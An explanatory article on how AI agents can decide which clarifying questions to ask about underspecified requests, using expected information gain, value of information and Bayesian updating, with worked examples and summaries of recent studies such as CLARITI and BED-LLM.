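# Choosing which clarifying question an AI agent should ask

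## What the agent is choosing between when it asks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as booking travel, searching the scientific literature or changing code. The person usually describes the task in a sentence or two, which often leaves something unclear. A clarifying question is one the agent asks the person, before acting or partway through, to find out what the request means. The agent could ask many such questions about almost any request, but answering each one takes some of the time the person hoped to save by delegating. The problem of choosing among questions is older than AI. Scientists picking an experiment and managers deciding whether to pay for a test face much the same choice, and most of the methods researchers now apply to language models come from statistics and decision theory.

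### Why requests leave things out

A request is underspecified when it lacks a detail that affects what the agent should do. Linguists regard underspecification as common in human language, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). Speakers omit what seems obvious to them. They may also omit what they cannot yet put into words, because they have no clear idea of what they need or do not know the technical terms.

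*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps in queries to deep research agents, which search the web and scholarly papers and then write long reports with citations. Three junior researchers put questions from their own work to one of these agents, DR Tulu, over two weeks. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the query until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query contained a detail that the first one lacked. In 45% of those 176 pairs, the first query lacked a limit of scope, such as a time period or a population. In 37% it lacked a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer; about a fifth lacked more than one. The sample covers three people and only the queries that failed at the first attempt, so it gives no estimate of how often requests in general are incomplete, but it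 is better evidence of what kinds of detail they lack.

The same team then removed details from benchmark questions, ran three agents on the full and reduced versions, and graded both answers against the full question. Without any of the important details, DR Tulu's average score on one benchmark fell from 0.79 to 0.29. On two other benchmarks, the share of its citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A user could therefore receive a well-sourced report on a different question. For example, one query concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the query didn't mention the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score halved.

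The agents asked the user a question in 0 to 18% of runs, depending on the agent, the benchmark and the missing detail, and in under 3% in most conditions, though they weren't told that a query might be incomplete. Most often they made a silent assumption, filling in the missing detail without asking about it or stating it.

Silent assumptions are sometimes correct. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models inferred 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to perform worse after a change of model or wording, sometimes losing more than 20% in accuracy. Some omissions do no harm. When Wen and colleagues cut the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, the answer still earned a perfect score. The agent therefore has to judge which missing details are worth asking about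 before it hears any answer.

### Why a few questions must do the work

An agent that asks about everything wastes much of the user's effort. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested agents that turn a plain-language request into a database query. The researchers told the agent how many questions to ask before it submitted the query. With a budget of two, most questions addressed an ambiguity that annotators had marked in the request. With a budget of ten, the agent asked on average 4.8 questions about marked ambiguities, 2.9 about noncritical points, and 1.8 that the user could not answer. Roughly half of the questions were therefore of little or no use. Agents without a set budget often stopped while relevant ambiguities remained, so simply telling agents to ask less would not have solved the problem.

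Unnecessary questions can also make the result worse. In the software tasks of *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew, because irrelevant or unusable answers entered the agent's context and offset any benefit from the additional answers. *Asking What Matters* trained a model to favour questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. These tests used a simulated user, a language model that is given the hidden intent and answers the agent's questions, so the saving in human effort is inferred from the number of questions.

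### The parts of the problem

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book my flight to the Berlin meeting." The agent knows when the meeting takes place and where the user lives. The only two things it doesn't know are whether the user wants to arrive the evening before or the same morning, and whether they want an aisle or a window seat.

An *interpretation* is one specific thing the request could mean, detailed enough to act on. The agent could make a booking from "arrive the evening before, in an aisle seat", but not from "a flight to Berlin" alone. The two open details give four interpretations. The agent's *belief* is its set of probabilities over these interpretations, called the *prior* before an answer and the *posterior* after it. Here the agent gives 90% to the evening before and 10% to the same morning, and 50% to each seat. The details are independent, meaning that learning the seat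 would not change the odds on the day, so the agent can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each combination. An evening arrival in an aisle seat has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

An *action* is something the agent can do to finish the task, in this case booking one of four tickets. The *loss* is how bad an action is when a given interpretation is correct. The loss is 20 units for a ticket on the wrong day and 1 unit for a wrong seat, and the two are added if both are wrong.

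| What the user means | Prior | Loss if the agent books evening, aisle | Evening, window | Morning, aisle | Morning, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening before, aisle | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Evening before, window | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Same morning, aisle | 0.05 | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Same morning, window | 0.05 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The *question cost* is the time and effort the user spends answering, measured in the same units as the loss so that the agent can compare the two. In the example, it is 0.6 for each question. All of the example's numbers are illustrative. A real agent would have to estimate the probabilities from things like the user's past trips, and the losses from how much a missed meeting or a cramped flight matters to this user.

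In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same quantities with language models. They prompted the model to state its probabilities over the possible intents, and they scored outcomes by utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. In one set of tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 units and a correct guess in an animal game 1, while each question carried a penalty of between 0.01 and 0.20. The researchers chose these penalties and applied the same one to every question in a run. They call accurately modelling a user's mental effort an open research challenge. The penalty is probably the least well-founded number in the calculation, since they did not base it on measurements of users.

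A *candidate question* is one that the agent has drafted and is comparing with others before asking any, such as "Would you like to arrive the evening before or that morning?" or "Aisle or window?" To compare candidates, the agent needs an *answer model*, which gives the probability of each answer to a question if a given interpretation is the true one. When the question is clear and the user is paying attention, the answer that matches the interpretation has a probability close to 1. If the agent asked a vague question like "Would you like a convenient flight?", the user would say yes under all four interpretations, so the answer wouldn't help the agent tell them apart.

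Bayes' rule combines the prior with the answer model. For an interpretation *i* and an answer *a*,

P(*i* | *a*) = P(*i*) × P(*a* | *i*) ÷ P(*a*),

where P(*a*) is the sum of P(*j*) × P(*a* | *j*) over every interpretation *j*. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, work through a case with an unreliable test, which behaves just like a question that people sometimes answer wrongly. An electronic component may or may not need adjustment before an engineer installs it. The prior probability that it is fine is 0.70. A fine component passes the test with probability 0.7, and a component that needs adjustment passes with probability 0.2. The chance of a component that is fine and passes is 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance of one that needs adjustment and passes is 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06. A pass therefore occurs with probability 0.55, and after a pass the probability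 that the component is fine rises to 0.49 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.89. A failed test would lower it to about 0.47. With a perfectly reliable answer the sum becomes trivial, because every interpretation that contradicts the answer drops to zero.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all interpretations, where *p* is the probability of each interpretation, and it is measured in bits. An even choice between two possibilities has one bit of entropy, an even choice among four has two, and certainty has none. A lopsided belief has less entropy than an even one over the same possibilities. Entropy does not depend on the losses, so a belief has the same entropy whether the loss from a mistake is 1 unit or 20.

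A question can be scored by its effect on entropy or on loss. *Expected information gain* (EIG) is how much, on average, the answer will reduce the entropy of the agent's belief. The *value of information* (VoI) is how much, on average, the answer will improve the outcome of the agent's best action.

### Whether to ask and which question to ask

An agent that can ask questions must decide whether to ask or to act on its current belief, and, if it asks, which question to ask. It can make one decision well and the other badly, for example by correctly recognizing that the Berlin request is incomplete but then asking about the user's choice of meal. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) treats the two as separate but coupled skills. The language models in its experiments learned neither skill from prompting alone. They either asked for clarification on every query or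 asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information.

A basic theorem of expected utility theory, set out in the lecture slides *Sequential Decisions*, holds that waiting for evidence is strictly better than deciding immediately if the evidence might change the decision and getting it imposes no burden. Only the burden of asking makes it reasonable for an agent to stop asking while some uncertainty remains.

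In the component example, the engineer's best course without a test is to adjust the component by hand. After a pass, the best course would be to leave it alone, so the test could change what the engineer does. Yet Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate an expected utility of 82 for adjusting without the test and 76 for testing first, once the price of the test is included, so the engineer should not run it. They list "do not experiment" as an option alongside the experiments, and an agent can likewise treat not asking as an option that imposes no burden and brings no information.

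Because the agent can also choose not to ask, a single rule determines both which question it asks and when it stops. In Dong and colleagues' method, the agent subtracts the question cost from the value of each candidate question and asks the one with the highest result, provided that result is positive. Otherwise, it stops asking and takes the best action under its current belief. After each answer, the posterior becomes the new prior and the agent repeats the comparison, so it can stop after one question with one user and after four with another.

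### Where the ideas come from

The first of the two scores comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he adapted Claude Shannon's work on communication to measure how much information an experiment provides, given what the experimenter already knew. He applied the measure to cases where the aim is to learn about the world, not to reach a decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer, at Harvard Business School, started from the decision. For each possible experiment, they worked out the best action after every possible result and averaged the utilities, then chose the experiment. Dong and colleagues trace the value of information to their work and to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two definitions of the term. It credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with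 the expected increase in utility, and a 1967 paper by Howard with the most that a decision maker should pay for the information. The two amounts are equal for someone who is risk-neutral and measures utility in money.

### The order of the task

Before an agent can score questions, it has to list the possible interpretations, give each a probability, and draft candidate questions that would tell them apart. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that decisions in general require a first selection of options worth considering, and they regarded that selection as a matter of intuition. If the agent's list omits same-morning arrival, no calculation will show that the day is worth asking about. The agent then scores the candidates and chooses a format for the best one, such as yes/no, multiple choice or an open question. The format affects how reliably the user can answer, so changing it may require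 a new score. After the user replies, the agent updates the probabilities and scores the remaining questions again. When none is worth asking, it books the flight.

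## Listing what the request could mean and drafting candidate questions

Researchers have recorded what a request leaves open in three main ways: as a set of complete solutions, a table of missing parameters, or a free-text list of gaps.

### Three ways to record what is unknown

To build a set of complete solutions, the agent drafts the whole task several times, filling in the missing details differently each time. Given the request "write a function to search for an item in a list", it might produce one program that returns true or false, one that returns the item's position, and one that returns every position where the item occurs. The differences between the programs show what the request left open, including details that nobody would have thought to put on a form. This works well for short programs, which are quick to write and which a computer can run and check, but badly for a forty-page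 report, which would take too long to draft twenty times. The samples can also be misleading, because a language model tends to repeat the same solution, and two programs that differ only in style count twice although they represent the same interpretation.

A variant that needs less computation lists descriptions of what the user might want instead of finished work. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose a small set of intents in plain language and to keep or drop earlier ones as the conversation goes on. They weight each intent by a model's rating of how well it fits the conversation so far. They don't use the probabilities the model assigns to the text, because typos and text length often affect those.

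A table of missing parameters lists the possible values of each open detail in its own row. The Berlin booking needs two rows, one for the day of arrival and one for the seat, with two values each. Ten details with three values each need only thirty entries in a table, although they combine into 59,049 complete interpretations. The format suits agents that call software tools, because each tool defines the parameters it needs, and the SAGE-Agent system keeps its uncertainty in such a table. However, separate rows cannot express a link between details, such as a user wanting a window seat only on daytime flights, and the table has no place for a detail its designer didn't foresee. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) contrasts this "slot-filling" approach with open-ended construction tasks, for which its system has no fixed list of slots or questions.

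A free-text list of gaps names what is missing without listing the values it could take, as in "the error message" or "what counts as a good result". Another system, InterOPT, keeps such a list. It suits details with too many possible values to write down. An agent can't list every error message a program might print, for example, but it can easily note that the user hasn't supplied one. However, a gap on its own has no probabilities attached, so the agent can't calculate how much an answer would help. *CLAIM* (2026) turns the gap back into a set of solutions when it scores a question. It simulates a user's answer, has several language models answer the original query again with that information added, and measures how far their answers now agree.

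An agent can often list every interpretation of a short factual question. The 575 ambiguous questions that *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) drew from a standard dataset averaged about 4.3 annotated interpretations. Requests to write software or plan a trip can have far more, and it may help to combine formats, such as a table for the travel details and a free-text list for everything else.

### When the true interpretation is missing

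An interpretation missing from the agent's list has a prior probability of zero, and no answer can raise it. If the missing interpretation is the correct one, the agent can ask several well-chosen questions, rule out all but one of the interpretations it listed, and become certain of a wrong one.

Suppose the user in the Berlin example wants to arrive two days early to visit a friend, and the agent asks whether to book the evening before or the same morning. If the user replies "neither", that answer was impossible under every interpretation the agent listed, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. This error is useful because it shows that the list is wrong. But a user in a hurry may pick the closer of the two options, and the agent would then have no sign that its list is wrong.

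The three formats are not equally likely to leave out what the user wants. Sampled solutions tend to miss unusual wishes, because a language model mostly produces typical solutions. A table can lack a value or a whole row, and the omission affects every user until someone fills it in. A free-text list can omit a gap, but the user supplies the value for each gap it includes, so the right value is never missing from the options. The free-text list is therefore the better choice when the agent has little idea what the user might say, even though it is the hardest of the three to score.

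The agent can reduce the risk of missing what the user meant by asking the model for a deliberately varied list of interpretations, drawing up a new list after each reply, and reserving some probability for "something else". It can also give the user a free-text option. A method called BED-LLM keeps the list accurate by discarding interpretations that contradict earlier answers, but this cannot add a missing interpretation.

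An agent can sometimes find a missing possibility by looking around before it asks a question. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), a robot that must find a requested object can move its camera before asking anything. In two of the nine test scenarios, the object is absent from the robot's first set of candidates. The comparison methods keep the camera still and base their questions on the first view, so in those scenarios they can ask only about the wrong objects.

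### Choosing a question by sampling solutions

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) give the most fully worked-out version of the solution-set approach in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. They divide a problem statement into requirements, which every acceptable solution must meet, and context, which may make some solutions preferable to others. Let *H* be the set of all solutions that meet the stated requirements, and *H*\* the set that the user would accept. The statement is ambiguous if *H* contains all of *H*\* and other solutions too. One of their examples is an instruction to remove "all elements that occur more than once" from a list of integers. Given 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, a program could return only 3, or it could keep one copy of each number and return 4, 3, 5. Both results fit the wording, but the user presumably wants only one of them.

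Under this definition, ambiguity is a property of the request, not of the model. A model may also produce conflicting solutions to a clear problem that is too hard for it, so disagreement among the samples suggests ambiguity but doesn't prove it.

The method has the model write several solutions that meet the requirements and, separately, draft a few questions. For each solution, it then works out how the user would answer each question if that solution were the right one. It asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly, adds the user's reply to the requirements, and starts again with new solutions.

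The preference for an even division follows from assuming that all the sampled solutions are equally likely. If a yes/no question is true of ten out of twenty solutions, either answer eliminates ten. If it is true of only one, the answer will usually be no and will eliminate just that one. Questions with more possible answers can eliminate more at once. The agent could even list all twenty and ask which is right, but the user would then have to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues favour questions with few possible answers that still divide the solutions evenly.

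Their first test was a game of twenty questions, shortened to ten, in which the model had to identify one of 15 animals without being given the list. Before each question, it named 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and drafted five yes/no questions. A model also checked the 20 animals against the earlier answers and removed those that didn't fit, which became more important as the answers accumulated. Asking for a "diverse and representative" list raised a measure of the sample's diversity from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty.

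The researchers compared this with a model that wrote a single question and with one that wrote five and picked the one it judged best. They also tried weighting the sampled animals by the model's own probabilities instead of equally. After ten questions, the model listed ten animals in ranked order. The score was 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was not on the list.

| Model | Sampled animals, equal weights | Sampled animals, model's own weights | Model picks from five drafts | Single draft |
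|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

Equal weights gave the best results with all three models. With two of them, using the model's own probabilities was worse than not sampling at all. This doesn't show that equal weights are always best. In the Berlin example, they would discard the evidence from the user's past trips about the day of arrival. They are safer when the only alternative is to rely on the model's tendency to favour some answers over others.

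The second test used programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder APPS. The agent could ask up to four questions, each of which either proposed a test case for the user to confirm or reject, or gave an input and asked what the program should return. A reference program supplied the replies, so they were always correct. The table shows the percentage of the agent's programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions, first with questions the model simply wrote and then with questions chosen by sampling.

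| Model | HumanEval, confirm a test | HumanEval, give the output | APPS, confirm a test | APPS, give the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.8 → 85.6 | 75.9 → 85.0 | 62.4 → 71.3 | 69.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 → 81.5 | 83.5 → 83.8 | 62.9 → 75.3 | 75.1 → 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.8 → 87.5 | 81.2 → 85.5 | 60.1 → 68.5 | 73.5 → 81.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.0 → 65.8 | 64.8 → 75.5 | 18.5 → 26.9 | 39.2 → 50.7 |

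Sampling improved every figure, but it takes more computation. By the researchers' count, the method needs about 125 model calls per question in the animal game with 20 solutions and five drafts, compared with one for a single draft. For code it needs about *N* + *M* calls, where *N* is the number of solutions and *M* the number of drafts, because the agent runs the programs to get the answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues consider this computation negligible compared with the value of a good answer. That view is reasonable for a consequential task but less so for a seat preference.

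### Does an explicit list lead to better questions?

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that a model asks better questions by reasoning over explicit solutions than by thinking directly about what to ask. Their animal game supports this fairly well for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o-mini, the method scored only 0.2 points higher than letting the model pick from its own five drafts, with a standard error of 0.1 on each score. The programming test can't show whether the conclusion holds, because the only questions in its baseline were ones the model asked without choosing from several drafts. Some of the improvement may come from having five drafts to choose from, whatever the method of choosing.

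The researchers also remark that stronger models gain less from sampling. This holds on HumanEval, where GPT-4o-mini already did well, but on APPS GPT-4o-mini gained more than any other model, by about 12 percentage points with either kind of question. It seems more likely that sampling helps when a model has room to improve and can write reasonable solutions. The tested models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results alone are weak evidence about current ones.

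Two later studies used newer models. In one of them, *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) adapted the game Battleship so that one player asks yes/no questions about hidden ships and a partner who sees the board answers. Their method samples possible boards, turns each draft question into a short program, and runs it on every sampled board to see how the answers would divide them. This raised the information per question by up to 0.227 bits. Without the method, 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o yielded no information; the method almost eliminated such questions. Weaker models benefited most, while GPT-5 already matched or beat the average human player unaided. The rules of Battleship define every possible board, so the set the method samples from always includes the true one, but the meanings an agent considers for an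 open-ended request may not include the one the user intended.

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had models identify one of 40 cities by asking questions, with or without a list of the cities not yet ruled out. Seeing the list raised Qwen3-30B Thinking's average information gain from 0.42 to 0.78 bits per question and cut the average number of questions it needed from 15 to 7. A version of the same model without extended reasoning found the city in 10% of games without the list and in all games with it. The researchers supplied a correct list, so a model that has to write its own will probably benefit less.

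The models also drafted better questions when they could see the list. The best question that Qwen3-30B Thinking considered on each turn was worth 0.88 bits on average without the list and 1.40 with it. Kobalczyk and colleagues show the model only the requirements when it drafts questions, and use the sampled solutions only to score them. An agent that has made a list should probably use it both to draft questions and to score them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do something similar by giving the model a summary of the current belief when it writes questions.

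Pedrozo and colleagues report that the models asked the best of their own drafts on just 19 to 36% of turns. These percentages likely understate the models' judgement, because the comparison uses the information gained under the true answer, which a model can't know in advance. A yes/no question can yield at most one bit on average, so a figure of 1.40 bits must include some lucky guesses.

Together, these studies give good reason to list the possibilities explicitly when they are well defined and the model is small or moderately capable. None of the studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, which may list the possibilities in their own reasoning without being told to. It is unknown whether a separate sampling step still improves those models' questions.

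### Which missing details affect the result

A question that divides the possibilities evenly is useful only if its answer affects the task and the user can give it. *Asking What Matters* began with two studies of the characteristics of such questions, then trained a small model to favour them.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) started from 112 badly underspecified reports of software problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real projects. They sorted the missing information into six categories: the error, the expected behaviour, how to implement the fix, how to reproduce the problem, the software version, and outside references. They then had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports three times each, leaving out different categories. On a sample of 700 rewrites, a coding agent solved 23.7% of the tasks, compared with 43.8% when it saw the full reports.

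They calculated Shapley values to find out which omissions mattered most. A Shapley value is one factor's share of a result that several factors jointly produced. Researchers calculate it by adding the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the result changes when that factor is added.

In this study, a statistical model predicted whether the agent would succeed. Information about the error had the largest average effect on the prediction, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, expected behaviour at 0.057 and outside references at 0.036. The error message may help most because it often names the file where the failure occurred, which gives the agent a place to start. But the confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the order a trend rather than a firm ranking.

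They also argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most. This claim is shaky because the paper's figures are inconsistent. A table lists error information as missing from 65% of the 112 reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text swaps the two percentages. If the table is right, the detail most often missing is also the most important, and asking about common omissions would be a good strategy.

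### Which questions users can answer

*Answerability* is whether the user can reliably answer the question as worded. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not, then looked for traits that separated the answerable questions from the rest.

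Answerable questions tended to ask for evidence the user could copy and share, such as an error log. They also tended to ask for exact values, such as the Python version in use, rather than an opinion on the best version. Their requests were usually small, such as a ten-line script that shows the fault rather than a description of the whole system. They tended to concern things the user could do or observe, such as running a test and sending the output, rather than predictions about the effects of reorganizing the code. These differences were statistically significant but small, with median effect sizes between 0.07 and 0.11.

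The measure is also only a stand-in for what people know. The writer of a report may well know more than they thought to include, and could easily run a test on request even if the report didn't include its output. The measure may therefore class some reasonable questions as unanswerable. It can also class a question as answerable because the writer copied the answer from a source that another user wouldn't have.

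If an agent drafts a relevant question that the user is unlikely to be able to answer, it should try rewording the question before discarding it. For example, few users could answer "What internal error handling logic failed?" "What does the error message say?" is about the same failure, and the user can answer it by looking at the screen.

### CLARITI and the value of better drafts

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a question-writing model that is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,000 examples, but it still often asked stock questions and asked about things the report already stated. They then used reinforcement learning, which gives the model higher rewards for better output. They gave each set of questions four scores, for asking about something new, avoiding generic or repeated questions, being answerable,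 and concerning categories with high Shapley values. A set that failed an early check scored zero on the later ones.

The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 tasks from shortened reports without any questions, and 41.6% from the full reports. With shortened reports, it solved 36.8% using CLARITI's questions and 35.6% using GPT-5's, a difference of only three tasks. The clearer difference is that CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5.

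The saving seems to come from asking about better subjects rather than asking easier questions. The two models had almost the same answerability scores, 0.373 and 0.369, so the full report could not answer well over half of either model's questions. But 26.4% of CLARITI's questions were about the error, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, success fell to 32.0%.

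Removing the reward for answerability had a bigger effect, cutting success to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this drop to useless answers cluttering the agent's context, but that doesn't seem to fully explain it. The answerability score fell only to 0.341, and GPT-5 nano reached 29.6% success with a score of 0.339.

### A checklist for discarding drafts

Scoring a question properly takes many model calls, so an agent saves effort by first discarding drafts that could never be worth asking. Four tests identify most of these drafts.

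| Discard the draft if | How the agent can check | Example for the Berlin booking |
|---|---|---|
| The user has already answered it | Try to answer it from the request and the conversation | "Which city are you flying to?" |
| The agent can find the answer itself | Look in the files, calendars and tools it has permission to use | "What time does the meeting start?" |
| This user cannot answer it | Consider what the user can see, remember or decide, and reword it if possible | "Which morning flight is least likely to be late?" |
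| No answer would change what the agent does | Write down the likely answers and the action that would follow each | "What is the meeting about?" |

The first test has to come before the third because a question the user has already answered would pass a check of whether the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues put their rewards in this order for the same reason. Their check for repetition is simple to copy. A second model tries to answer each draft question from the request alone, and the question is kept if that model replies that it doesn't know.

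The second test depends on the agent's tools. In software work, an agent with access to the user's machine can often check which version is installed, yet about a fifth of GPT-5's questions in the CLARITI study were about versions and settings. Looking first can also improve a question the agent still needs to ask. In some of the robot trials in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, a closer look can't show which object the user means, but it can give the robot better details to mention in its question.

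The third test is about the particular person the agent is talking to, so the agent should use whatever it knows about them. The traits of answerable questions are based on what a typical person reporting a fault can answer. The developer who wrote the program might easily answer a question about its internal workings, while an assistant booking travel for a manager might not know which seat the manager likes.

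For the fourth test, the agent can borrow a step from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), in which a model writes out all the replies a user might give to a question and a final answer for each. If the final answers are all the same, the question has no practical use. The agent must also be able to use the reply. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gave models a perfect clarification of ambiguous questions and found that it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much more than Qwen3-8B, which often lacked the factual knowledge to answer even the clarified version. An agent that lacks this knowledge would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

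Sometimes none of the draft questions is worth asking. For one SWE-bench report, GPT-5 nano wrote only questions that the report already answered, and GPT-5 wrote only questions that the user could not answer, so CLARITI asked nothing.

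## Scoring questions by expected information gain

The agent still has to rank the draft questions that pass these checks. It can rank them by expected information gain, which depends only on its belief and the answer model, not on the losses.

### Two formulas for one quantity

Let *I* be the unknown interpretation, *A* the user's answer and H the entropy. The first formula follows directly from the definition:

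EIG = H(*I*) − Σ P(*a*) × H(*I* | *a*),

where the sum runs over every possible answer *a*. H(*I*) is the entropy of the belief before the question, and H(*I* | *a*) is its entropy once the agent has applied Bayes' rule to the answer *a*.

In the Berlin example, the belief starts with 1.47 bits of entropy. The even choice of seat contributes 1 bit and the 90/10 belief about the day contributes 0.47, which add up because the two details are independent. Either answer to "Aisle or window?" removes only the uncertainty about the seat, so the question yields 1 bit. The question about the day yields 0.47 bits, since the agent could already guess the answer nine times out of ten. EIG therefore ranks the seat question higher, even though a ticket for the wrong day is twenty times as bad as a wrong seat. In the framework of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the advantage of asking over acting reduces to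 EIG under special conditions, including that asking carries no penalty.

The second formula swaps the roles of interpretation and answer:

EIG = H(*A*) − Σ P(*i*) × H(*A* | *i*),

where the sum runs over every interpretation *i*. H(*A*) measures how unsure the agent is about what the user will reply. H(*A* | *i*) measures how unsure it would still be about the reply if it knew that *i* was the true interpretation. When the question is clear and the user answers reliably, the interpretation settles the reply, so the second term is zero and EIG is simply the entropy of the reply. The agent expects "aisle" and "window" equally often, which gives 1 bit. It expects "the evening before" nine times out of ten, which gives 0.47.

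The formulas agree because of Bayes' rule. Dividing both sides of the rule by P(*i*) gives

P(*i* | *a*) ÷ P(*i*) = P(*a* | *i*) ÷ P(*a*).

The left side is the factor by which the answer changes the probability of the interpretation, and the right side is the factor by which knowing the interpretation would change the probability of the answer. If we take the logarithm of each side and average over all pairs of interpretation and answer, weighted by each pair's probability, the left side becomes the first formula and the right side becomes the second.

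Raiffa and Schlaifer's electronic component is a good check because the second term isn't zero there. The component has a 0.70 probability of being fine, so the engineer's belief has 0.88 bits of entropy. A pass lowers this to 0.50 bits, while a failed test raises it to almost 1 bit because it leaves the engineer with nearly even odds. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the entropy after the test averages 0.72 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.16 bits. A single answer can leave an agent less certain than before, but the average entropy over all answers is never higher than the entropy before asking. The second formula gives the same gain, since the test result has 0.99 bits of entropy and would still have 0.83 bits on average if the engineer already knew the state of the component.

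The second formula is usually easier to compute. The first requires the agent to work out a new belief for every possible answer to every draft question, then measure the entropy of each belief over interpretations that may be numerous and a paragraph long. The second needs only the probability of each reply under each interpretation, and a yes/no or multiple-choice question has only a few possible replies. A language model can also answer a question like "If this user wants an aisle seat, how will they answer?" in one word, and a program can often read the probability of each possible word directly from the model.

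### How unreliable answers reduce the gain

Suppose a yes/no question splits the agent's belief evenly, but the user gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, perhaps because the wording is confusing. The agent still expects "yes" and "no" equally often, so H(*A*) is 1 bit. But even if it knew the true interpretation, it would be only 80% sure of the reply, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The question therefore yields 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit if the user always answered correctly.

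| Wrong answers | EIG of an even yes/no question, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.00 |

The first few percentage points of error in the user's answers lower a question's EIG the most. In the Berlin example, the user might be an assistant who is booking for a manager and only half-remembers which seat the manager likes. If the user gets the seat wrong more than about 12% of the time but knows the day for certain, the day question has the higher EIG.

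An agent that looks only at H(*A*) would miss this, because that term stays at 1 bit however unreliable the answers are. Choosing the question that divides the interpretations most evenly, as Kobalczyk and colleagues do, has the same weakness because it assumes that each interpretation leads to exactly one answer.

### How BED-LLM chooses a question

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest application of these formulas to language models. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that uses measures such as Lindley's to choose experiments. The method works with an existing language model without further training. Its main test is the game of 20 questions, in which the possible targets take the place of interpretations.

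On each turn, the method first asks the model for a varied list of at least 15 targets that fit the answers so far. The model writes the whole list at once so that it can avoid repeats. When Choudhury and colleagues instead sampled 200 celebrities one at a time, a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, came up repeatedly.

The method then checks the list, because language models often fail to account for earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male. For each target and each earlier question, the model estimates the probability of the user's actual answer, and the method rejects the target if that probability is below 0.2. It keeps targets from the previous turn that also fit the latest answer, and it prompts the model for more names if too few remain.

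All surviving targets get equal weight, as in Kobalczyk and colleagues' method. In the Berlin example, equal weights would raise the day question's score to 1 bit, the same as the seat question's.

Next, the model sees the list and drafts 15 questions that would divide it into roughly equal groups. For each draft and each target, the method reads off the model's probabilities for the possible replies. It then estimates the gain with the second formula:

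EIG ≈ H(average of the *N* reply distributions) − average of the *N* separate entropies,

where *N* is the number of targets and each reply distribution gives the probability of every reply if one particular target is correct. The method asks the draft with the highest estimate, adds the reply to the record, and begins the next turn. If only one target is left, it guesses that one.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the estimate with a guessing game in which the player already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. The remaining candidates include Barack Obama, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley. They made up the numbers for this example.

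| Draft question | Entropy of the reply | Average entropy if the target is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

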